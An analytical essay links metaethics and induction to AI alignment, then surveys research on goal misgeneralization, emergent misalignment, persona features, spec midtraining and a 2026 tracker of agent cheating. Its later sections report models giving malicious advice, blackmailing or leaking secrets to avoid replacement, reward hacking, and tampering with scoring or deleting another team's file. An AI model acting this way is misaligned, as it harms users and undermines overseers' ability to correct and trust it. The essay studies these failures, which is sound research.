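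David Enoch, a realist, has replied that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed creatures to value what helps them survive, so if he is right, their values would have ended up roughly in line with the truth, even though the truth had no influence on them. But we would expect evolution to produce the judgment that survival is good whether or not it was true, so Enoch has to assume one of the values in question to defend the rest.

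The dilemma casts doubt on the hope that any intelligent system would reach the same values by thinking carefully, but it does not show that human values are complicated. Evolution could have produced a compact set of values, such as "care for your family and return favours", as easily as a complicated one. Street holds that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's starting values and what follows from them. On this view, "make your values consistent with one another and with the facts" might be a compact rule for normative judgment, but it would lead agents with different starting values to different conclusions. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would not be making a mistake by his own standards.

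## The case that normative judgment and induction are on a par

Someone who expects the emeralds dug up after 2100 to be blue can be as consistent as Street's Caligula. Most of us would still say that this person ought to expect green ones. This "ought" is as normative as the one in "Caligula ought not to torture people". If good inductive reasoning depends on norms, then an argument that values are arbitrary or have no compact core may count equally against induction.

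### Companions in guilt

In *The Normative Web*, the philosopher Terence Cuneo (2007) bases his defence of moral realism on this comparison. He compares moral facts, such as the fact that a law is unjust, with *epistemic facts*, which concern reasons for belief, such as the fact that believing in astrology is unreasonable.

1. If moral facts do not exist, then epistemic facts do not exist.
2. Epistemic facts exist.
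3. Therefore, moral facts exist.
4. If moral facts exist, moral realism is true.
5. Therefore, moral realism is true.

Philosophers call this a *companions-in-guilt* argument. It defends morality against an objection by pointing out that the same objection applies to something we can't do without.

The accusation comes from *error theorists*, who hold that all moral judgments are mistaken. Cowie explains their reasoning in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015). If I see a stranger being cruel and judge that he ought to stop, I assume that he has a reason to stop even if he enjoys the cruelty and his society permits it. Reasons that do not depend on anyone's desires or customs are called *categorical*. Error theorists deny that categorical reasons exist, mainly because such reasons would be irreducibly normative, meaning that they could not be described in purely non-normative terms.

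The first premise is that this reasoning would also rule out reasons for belief. If a departure board shows a train leaving at 08:25, a traveller has a reason to believe that it leaves then, whether or not she wants to believe it, so her reason seems categorical too.

Cuneo supports the second premise by describing what would follow if there were no epistemic facts. Nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts. No belief would be justified or irrational, and no argument would support its conclusion. Cowie answers that error theorists can accept that the departure board is evidence about the train, and deny only that the traveller has a categorical reason to believe what the evidence supports. They already deny that torturing innocent people is wrong, so they are unlikely to give up their theory because it also denies that the traveller has such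 a reason.

### Can "reasonable" be defined without norms?

Heathwood (2018) attacks the first premise in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, though reluctantly, because he is a moral realist and would have liked Cuneo's argument to work. He uses a test that goes back to G. E. Moore's "open question" argument of 1903. We suppose that a proposed definition of a word fits every case, then imagine someone who agrees that the definition applies to something but refuses to apply the word. If that person must be confused about what the word means, the definition may capture its whole meaning, but if the person merely seems to disagree with us, it does not.

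Someone who says that Joe has a niece but is not an uncle, because an uncle must have a nephew, does not understand the word "uncle". By contrast, suppose we decide that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and another philosopher says that enjoying someone else's pain has no value at all. We may think she is wrong, but she still understands the word "good".

Heathwood then applies the test to reasonable belief, which he provisionally defines as belief in what is likely given one's evidence. Sally sees wet streets in the morning and says that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but that it would not be reasonable for her to believe it did. This sounds confused. Heathwood concludes that "reasonable" can be defined in terms of probability, whereas "good" has no such definition. Epistemic facts could then exist even if there are no irreducibly normative facts.

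Cuneo and Kyriacou reject Heathwood's contrast in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*. Their objection about probability, as Heathwood presents it, concerns what "likely" means in the definition. It cannot refer to physical chance. If a coin secretly has tails on both sides, the chance of ten tails in a row is 100%, but someone with every reason to think the coin is fair should not expect ten tails. If "likely" refers to what an ideally rational person would expect, the definition contains a norm. Heathwood answers that there is an objective relation between a body of evidence and a claim, much as there is an objective fact about what a person's beliefs logically entail.

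But unlike entailment, support from evidence usually requires a prior. One of the contrived universal priors gives the next emerald only a 50% chance of being green after 2,700 years of seeing a green one every day. Someone could accept that calculation and still say it is reasonable to expect green, without being confused about the word "reasonable". We could pick a better prior, but people who understand the word could disagree about which one is better. Sally's remark sounds confused only until someone specifies which prior makes rain likely. Heathwood could insist that the right relation exists even if nobody can write it down, but a moral realist could say the same about goodness.

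Cowie argues that Cuneo's argument fails whether or not Heathwood is right. If reasons for belief are simply relations of evidence, then they are not irreducibly normative, and the first premise is false. If they are something more, an error theorist can accept that there is evidence but deny that there are reasons for belief, so Cuneo has not established the second premise. Cowie thinks they are something more. Suppose you had good evidence about the number of tiles on a stranger's roof and no possible use for the answer. The evidence would support a conclusion, but it's doubtful that you ought to form a belief about the number.

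He also suggests why beliefs might have a standard that values lack. The test of a belief is whether it is true, while the test of a desire is whether it is satisfied. By that test, nothing is wrong with the desires of an agent that wants only paperclips and makes a great many of them. This difference is more persuasive than the one about definitions, because it doesn't depend on which prior is right and it fits the point that failed predictions correct beliefs but not aims.

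Even if Cuneo's argument succeeded, it would show only that moral facts exist. Intelligent agents would then have something to agree about, but they might not be able to state it briefly, just as no short formula describes the coastline of Africa. Nor would the existence of moral facts imply that training would lead agents to care about them.

### Adjusting rules to judgments

Induction and ethics may also be on a par in how people justify their principles. Cuneo and Kyriacou describe someone who sees what looks like a table and does not notice a small sign saying it is a painting. It seems reasonable for her to believe there is a table, so Heathwood says the unread sign is not part of her evidence. He is happy for philosophers to shape their theory of evidence to fit such judgments.

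Goodman had recommended this method for induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He held that we justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. "Some As are B, so all As are B" seems a good rule until someone applies it to wax or to grue emeralds, and then we change the rule. A gambler who expects tails after five heads may give up that inference when he sees that it conflicts with the rule that coin tosses are independent. Goodman knew that this method of justification was circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous.

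John Rawls adopted the method for ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named the resulting state *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose I believe that a doctor should always do whatever saves the most lives. This implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. I could accept that conclusion, or change the principle by adding that doctors may not kill one person to save others. I then have to check what the new principle implies about other cases, such as withdrawing treatment. I reach equilibrium when my principles and my judgments about cases support one another and further reflection doesn't lead me to revise them.

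If this is how people justify both kinds of principle, we cannot dismiss ethics just because it rests on intuitions. But equilibrium may not be enough to justify a principle in either subject. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman in 1980 that reasoning can be in equilibrium and still be bad, since some people might accept the gambler's inference, and a rule that permits it, even after careful reflection.

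A defender of induction can answer that inductive judgments can also be checked against observed outcomes. The gambler who counts how often tails follows five heads will find that it does about half the time. This check is important, but it cannot help us choose between green and grue, since both fit every emerald examined before 2100.

Observation cannot provide the whole justification for induction, any more than it can for ethics, even if we appeal to past experience with similar hypotheses. A prediction that emeralds would turn blue in 1900 would have failed, and so would one about 2000. But this record fits both the rule that such predictions always fail and the rule that they fail until 2100. To prefer the first rule, we have to reason in the way that the record was supposed to justify.

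Normative judgment and induction still differ in what happens to mistakes. The regret bound implies that a learner that gives "emeralds are always green" an initial weight of only one in a thousand loses at most about 10 bits in total if emeralds do stay green, however many grue-like hypotheses it considers.

Something like evidence can sometimes count against a moral mistake. In 1788 British campaigners against the slave trade published a diagram of the ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly traders packed people into its hold, and it helped turn many readers against the trade. Those readers could not reconcile what they saw with their principles. But a trader who did not care about the people in the hold could study the same diagram and learn only how the ship was loaded. By contrast, a green emerald in 2101 will count against the grue hypothesis for anyone who believed it, whatever that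 person cares about.

### Compact principles in ethics

Ethics has several principles that are as short as "prefer the simplest hypothesis". The golden rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. Immanuel Kant's principle of *universalizability* tells them to act only on rules that they could will everyone to follow. Utilitarianism, in its classical form, tells them to choose the action *a* with the largest value of

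Σ *h*ᵢ(*a*), summed over everyone affected

where *h*ᵢ(*a*) is the happiness that person *i* will have if they choose *a*.

Utilitarianism easily passes the test of compactness, and it seems to have a good claim to sufficiency. Given the probabilities and utilities of the possible outcomes, we can use it to decide what to do about medicine, taxes and broken promises without a separate rule for each.

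But the numbers depend on further choices. Suppose a policy raises Ann's happiness by 3 and lowers Ben's by 2. The total rises by 1, so utilitarians should support the policy. If we decide that one unit on Ben's scale represents twice as much happiness as one on Ann's, the total falls by 1 and they should oppose it. The formula does not specify how to compare the two scales, or whether to maximize total or average happiness when population size can change. A thousand people at level 10 have a higher average than three thousand at level 5, but a lower total (10,000 compared with 15,000).

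Utilitarianism is about as hard to apply exactly as Solomonoff's rule. Nobody can trace all the effects of an action, so utilitarians usually rely on rules of thumb such as "keep your promises", and they need judgment to know when to make an exception.

The usual objection to these principles is that people dispute them and need judgment to apply them. Philosophers who have studied utilitarianism for years still disagree about whether malicious pleasure has any value. Kant pointed out that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue against the judge, who would not want to go to prison either. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that Kant's own principle is useless until someone specifies which descriptions of an action are relevant. For example, a man who makes a false promise to get a loan could not will that everyone do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises, but he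 might will that everyone with his exact name and birthday do so.

Anscombe's problem closely resembles Goodman's. In both cases, a general rule gives sensible results only if we describe things in suitable terms, and the rule does not supply those terms. "Prefer the simplest hypothesis" needs a language in which to measure simplicity, and a practical learner also needs a list of hypotheses to compare. People also disagree about this principle. Norton denies that simplicity has any general authority, and researchers who accept that it has some disagree about whether it means smooth curves, few parameters or short programs. So if disagreement or the need for judgment shows that ethics lacks a simple core, it also shows that induction lacks one.

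Mistakes about simplicity are still easier to correct than mistakes about how to compare Ann's scale with Ben's. More data will usually correct someone who starts with a poor language, and researchers who disagree about which kind of simplicity to prefer can test their methods on new cases. But a mistake in comparing the two scales can change the thousandth decision as easily as the first, and we can't detect it by checking past decisions.

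Reflection might instead bring moral theories together. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that three moral theories, in their best versions, support the same principles. The three are Kantian ethics, contractualism (which bases morality on principles that everyone could accept) and rule consequentialism (which holds that the best rules are those with the best results). He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. If Parfit is right, ethics may have a compact core that several traditions have described differently, though many philosophers think he made the theories agree only by revising them heavily.

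Even without such an agreement, the familiar principles give similar answers to most everyday questions. They all imply that torturing strangers for fun is wrong and that helping a lost child is good. Their answers differ more in unusual cases, such as whether it would be good to replace humanity with happier creatures. If a system were trained on everyday examples, its good behaviour in those cases would therefore not reveal which principle it had learned.

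### Are human values cheap to learn?

Perhaps a system can learn human values without anyone reducing them to a principle. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so the ability to judge should hold up better in new situations.

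His first piece of evidence comes from how developers train language models on human ratings. They often train a *reward model* to predict the ratings, then use its scores to train the language model. The reward model can be a small addition to a large network, sometimes just a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On a network the size of Chinchilla, such a layer would have about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 70 billion in the network itself.

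Millidge explains this by saying that values come mostly "for free" with a general understanding of the world, because people write about their values constantly. In terms of description length, human values might take very many bits to describe from scratch but few bits to describe to a learner that already knows a lot about people:

K(values | knowledge of people) could be much smaller than K(values)

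This is a good answer to the claim that values are too complicated for a machine to learn, but it also applies to undesirable targets. A network that models people well enough to identify what is good for them can probably also identify what will flatter them, and a layer of the same size could pick out either. So a reward model's small size is weak evidence that it has picked out the right target.

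He also points out that a system judging whether something is good can be cautious and treat uncertain cases as bad, while a system trying to bring something about has to handle its uncertainty much more precisely. Such caution works well if a safe alternative is available and the system can detect its own uncertainty. It does not help with a reward model that has confidently learned to prefer flattery.

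Third, Millidge thinks judging an outcome is easier than achieving it, in roughly the way that checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. The comparison works best for fully described outcomes. It is easy to see that a world without malaria would be better, but very hard to eliminate malaria. However, an AI system also has to judge actions, and whether a new economic policy is good depends on effects that may be as hard to predict as a proof is to find. People can also disagree about whether a presidency was good even when they agree about everything the president did.

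His last two reasons are that far more people can criticize an outcome than can produce a better one, and that small children know what they want long before they can get it. The evidence about children is less relevant than it looks, because children judge by their own desires, whereas an AI system would have to judge by somebody else's.

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's premise, one participant asked why values should be any different from knowledge. They argued that reality and values are both complicated, but people learn both from their surroundings using much the same brain, so there might be a simple process for learning either. Another participant agreed that alignment has a relatively simple core, though a less simple one than competence, because some human-specific content has to be built in. They guessed that this content was fewer than 1,000 items, and probably fewer than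 100, each about as complicated as a very crude face detector.

Nobody has written out such a list, so the numbers are only a guess, but the human genome sets a loose upper limit. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The inherited part of people's values has to fit into that, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. This is far less than Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes, though people may need a human upbringing as well as human genes to acquire human values.

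The participant who gave this estimate still worried about alignment, mainly because of feedback rather than complexity. They thought almost any demanding long-term goal rewards competence, but very few sources of reward favour alignment.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A con artist may understand a lonely widow's hopes better than her own children do, and use that understanding to take her savings. The con artist *represents* her values accurately but does not *act on* them. A machine could do the same. Suppose a system consists of a model that predicts the effects of each action, including how people would feel about them, a goal that scores those effects, and a procedure that chooses the action with the highest score. Better predictions would make the system better at achieving its goal, whatever the goal was. If the goal gave no weight to what people wanted, understanding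 them better would only help the system overcome their resistance.

This is the best reply to Millidge, because nearly all his evidence concerns the ability to judge. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise holds that AI systems' mistakes about what their supervisors want will not be the main obstacle. It argues that neural networks' bias towards simplicity helps smart behaviour carry over to new cases more than it helps aligned behaviour.

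Millidge and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than the title of Millidge's essay suggests. Millidge mostly uses "alignment" to mean understanding values, whereas Yudkowsky is talking about what a system pursues. Millidge says it is trivial to make a system that works by explicit planning plan for a given goal, but he admits he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that also relies on learned habits, as people do.

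His argument still makes the remaining problem smaller. If a network already accurately represents what people value, training only has to connect that representation to the system's choices, and "do what this part of the network scores highly" is a short instruction.

The connection would have to survive heavy use, though. Millidge acknowledges that a system optimizing directly against a reward model may find cases that the model gets wrong, especially if the system is much more powerful than the model. Suppose that one in every 10,000 possible plans is harmful but gets a higher score than any good plan. A system that considers 16 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score will choose a harmful one with probability

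1 − 0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.16%

If it considers 100,000 plans, the probability is more than 99.99%. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the more capable system is far more likely to find its mistakes.

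## How values generalize in trained models

Yudkowsky and Millidge disagree about how a system's aims generalize beyond its training, and experiments on trained models provide some evidence. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct beliefs but nothing corrects aims. If so, a model's skills should usually generalize further than its good conduct. Millidge argues that a model that understands people has little more to learn to acquire values. If so, good conduct should generalize at least as far as skills do.

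If a model's values have a compact core, with one variable governing its behavior in many areas, then training that changes its behavior in one area should change it in the others too. If its values are many separate habits, that training should leave its behavior elsewhere mostly unchanged.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the networks still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

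They call this *goal misgeneralization*. A system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. To separate it from mere incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. This definition requires a prior over goals, P(R), and the example of the losing chess player showed that behaviour alone can't provide one.

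Researchers trained an agent in a maze game by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network's inductive bias. Similarly, when an agent is trained on levels where a coin is always at the right end, "run right" seems to be easier to learn than "find the coin".

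These results fit Yudkowsky's prediction, but the experiment's design explains part of the asymmetry. The layout of the levels varied, so the agent had to learn general skills to do well, whereas the coin never moved. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it in new places. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level later found coins anywhere.

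So a little variety of the right kind in training can correct an agent's aim, but the designers have to know which kind. In another maze, the reward was cheese placed somewhere in a region at the top right. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably showed where the cheese was.

It is also unclear whether the coin agent had the wrong goal or never noticed the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. If the agent could not perceive the coin, it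 is a poor model of a system that understands what people want and pursues something else. Language models are a better test because they represent a great deal about human values before anyone trains their behavior.

### Bad conduct that spreads

In February 2025, researchers reported that a small amount of training on insecure code could make a language model malicious in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller journal account. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

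The fine-tuned model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included a suggestion that a user tired of their husband consider hiring a hitman, and a claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

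Their control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. They trained another model on the same flawed answers but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did a model trained on secure code or one trained to comply with harmful requests.

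This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's values are many unrelated habits. But the effect has limits, since misaligned answers were more common when the questions resembled the training data in format, for example when the model had to answer in code. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and the effect was again strongest for questions formatted like the training examples.

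Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why training produces the broad change when a narrow one would fit the data as well. They showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and remain normal otherwise if training penalizes every change in its answers on other subjects. But the broad solution fitted the training examples better for a change of the same size and was less affected by small disturbances to the parameters, so they conclude that it is more efficient and more stable. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, likewise found that mixing good examples into the training data was not enough to prevent such side effects, and that a penalty on changed answers worked better.

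Description length may explain why trained models tend to learn broad traits instead of narrow ones. For a learner that already knows a lot about people, "act maliciously" is shorter than "act maliciously on medical questions and normally otherwise", just as "green" is shorter than "green until 2100 and blue afterwards". Simplicity bias therefore seems to help both predictions and conduct generalize, but it will extend whatever character the examples suggest, good or bad.

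### One variable or several

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside the model. They first reproduced the effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each active only occasionally.

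1. They trained the autoencoder on the activity that ordinary training text produces in GPT-4o, and got 2.1 million features.
2. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones, to see whether the answers changed.
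4. They ended up with ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

Wang and colleagues found that one feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most effectively. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

This looks like a compact normative variable. Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits (log₂ 2,100,000), plus a few more to specify how strongly to turn it up or down. The variable also affects what the model does, whereas Millidge's evidence was mainly about the ability to judge. But the description is this short only if you already have the model and its list of features, which take up many gigabytes. The same was true of the small reward models that Millidge discussed.

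Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the change to broad misalignment takes little information to specify. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and gives the model much less information than a full example of bad advice. They infer that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a character such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

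The change was just as easy to undo. After fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples, the model that had learned to write insecure code no longer showed any misalignment. If one variable does govern much of a model's behavior, a small amount of training can improve or ruin that behavior.

One variable probably doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found several features that had become weaker and could restore good behaviour when strengthened. Many of these did little to make a normal model misaligned when weakened, so they are not just the toxic feature in reverse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent characters at all. As evidence, it reports that models trained on insecure code answered quite differently from ordinary models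 playing toxic characters.

Real cheating also affects models less uniformly than invented bad advice does. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up on this result. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

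### Values or human text?

The toxic persona feature might reflect something that bad values have in common, or only the way people write about bad characters. Villains in fiction tend to lie, threaten people and admire tyrants, and very few are malicious only about software security. Representing villainy as a single trait would therefore be an efficient way for a model to predict such text. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) favours an explanation of this kind, in which models learn different personas from their training data.

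*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* complicates this explanation. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. Those numbers meant nothing to a human reader, so human associations with them cannot have transmitted the misalignment. Such transmission mostly fails between unrelated models, which suggests that the numbers act on internal features shared by the model that generates them and the model trained on them. But those features could themselves have come from human text.

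Separating the two explanations would require training a model on text in which cruelty, dishonesty and carelessness occurred independently, then testing whether bad conduct still spread from one kind to another. Which explanation is right matters less for today's language models, which all learn from human text, than for a future system that learns mainly from its own experience. Such a system might not represent good and bad conduct as a single contrast.

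Even if a variable of this kind exists, it would be a limited core. It separates villains from helpful assistants, a distinction on which nearly everyone agrees. These experiments give no evidence that it could settle how to compare one person's happiness with another's, or whether a larger population is better than a happier one.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

If bad conduct can spread from a narrow set of examples, good conduct might too. Developers have tried to encourage this through *midtraining*, an extra training stage after the main training on general text and before the stages that shape behaviour.

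OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The first copy read 230,000 documents, about 340 million words or parts of words, describing AIs that faced a temptation and behaved well. The second read the same number of documents about AIs that behaved badly, and the third read neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

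The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, but differed less on questions from an AI safety textbook. In more varied conversations, the two copies trained on documents usually got similar scores. On tasks where they acted as agents, all three copies did about equally well on average.

On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs, and both did better than the model trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document might make alignment more salient, which later training could build on. If so, the documents taught the models what good and bad conduct are without giving them a tendency toward either.

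The researchers note that they tried only one kind of document, that 340 million words may have been too few, and that a model might also behave better because it had learned to recognize tests. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can absorb a large amount of text about good conduct without much effect on how it acts.

### Identical training, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports much larger effects from a different design. It used documents about a *model spec*, a statement of how a developer intends its model to behave and why.

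The simplest experiment used two specs that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. In one spec, the reason was that the model values affordable things, and in the other, that it values American things. Two copies of a small language model were each trained on documents about one of the specs, and then both were fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

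The conversations about cheese fit both values equally well, just as the observed emeralds are both green and grue. The documents the models had read earlier determined which generalization they adopted. Those documents gave one explanation of the conversations a much shorter description length than the other. They supplied the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs to infer preferences from behaviour.

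Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, testing models as email agents at a company. Each model learned from the emails that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data were simple conversations, very different from the test.

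| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the combined training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. With the documents, the Qwen2.5 model also needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same level. But when the researchers used far more fine-tuning data with written reasoning, the Qwen3 model did about as well without the documents. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so this test could no longer measure a difference between them.

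Another experiment compared a spec containing five bare rules with two longer specs, one that added explanations and one that added more detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. The Qwen2.5 model reinterpreted its safety policies as reasons for doing harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. This is some evidence that a model generalizes better from the reasons behind a rule than from a longer list of rules.

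### Rewarding good conduct

A third approach is to reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They rewarded the model for showing these traits, and gave a second model the same amount of ordinary training.

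The model with the extra rewards did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Improvements were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and declines were on 3.

The version of the experiment most relevant to a core of values used new conversations only about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones for deception and cheating. On programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is still a poor score, but training on medical honesty had made the model less likely to cheat at programming. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in other areas.

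The gains depended on what the researchers rewarded. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked. Some of the gains came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

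The training also raised the model's scores by 4.7 points on science questions and 7.1 points on software engineering. Part of its improvement may therefore come from working more carefully in general, rather than from better values.

The reward also seemed to make good conduct harder to undo with further training. After Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the model trained with the special rewards. They did not test a model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have protected the model equally well.

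Before training anything, the researchers compared the scores of many OpenAI models on different alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, although a model that did well on one test should have done well on the others if one trait lay behind them all. By Thomson's reasoning about mental abilities, a correlation this small can arise without any shared trait. If each test drew on a random tenth of a large number of unrelated habits, the correlation would be about 0.1. One factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, which is more structure than chance would produce, so the tests do have something in common. But these results are much weaker support for a single variable than the transfer from health to programming.

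### How the results might fit together

The three studies of good conduct seem to conflict, possibly because their training methods differed. Documents may affect how a model generalizes from examples of its own conduct, and do little if no such examples follow. In the study of stories about AI, the later training consisted of mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, so it contained no such examples. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conduct, and Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct directly.

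The amount of training text does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues used about 41 million words or parts of words in the email tests, roughly an eighth as many as the OpenAI study. But their documents were closer to the behaviour they tested. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, then tested whether models would do harm to avoid replacement. The OpenAI study included a similar test, in which a model could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. This was the only conversational test on which training on documents about good AIs led to clearly better behaviour than training on documents about bad ones.

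Another possibility is that long reinforcement learning erases the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues warn that their method may not work under heavy reinforcement learning. But Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a study of Anthropic's Claude models in which some benefits of reading explanations remained after later reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet settled the question by testing every combination of documents, examples and heavy reinforcement learning on the same model.

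On either explanation, good conduct can generalize well beyond the situations in which a model learned it. This counts against Yudkowsky's premise that alignment has no core that training would easily find, at least for current language models. But his conclusion is about systems far outside their training distribution, and all of these tests use situations that researchers can set up and grade. The experiments with bad advice also show that the quality of the feedback matters a lot, because a model can generalize from flawed examples as widely as from good ones.

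### Cheating among the leading models

The leading models behave differently from one another, which we might not expect if training easily found a core of good conduct. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The table combines figures taken directly from the tracker with tracker figures reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

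| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain because there were only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, for example, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

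Cheating rates also depend on the test. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it afterwards. A low cheating rate on one set of tasks therefore does not show that a model is generally averse to cheating.

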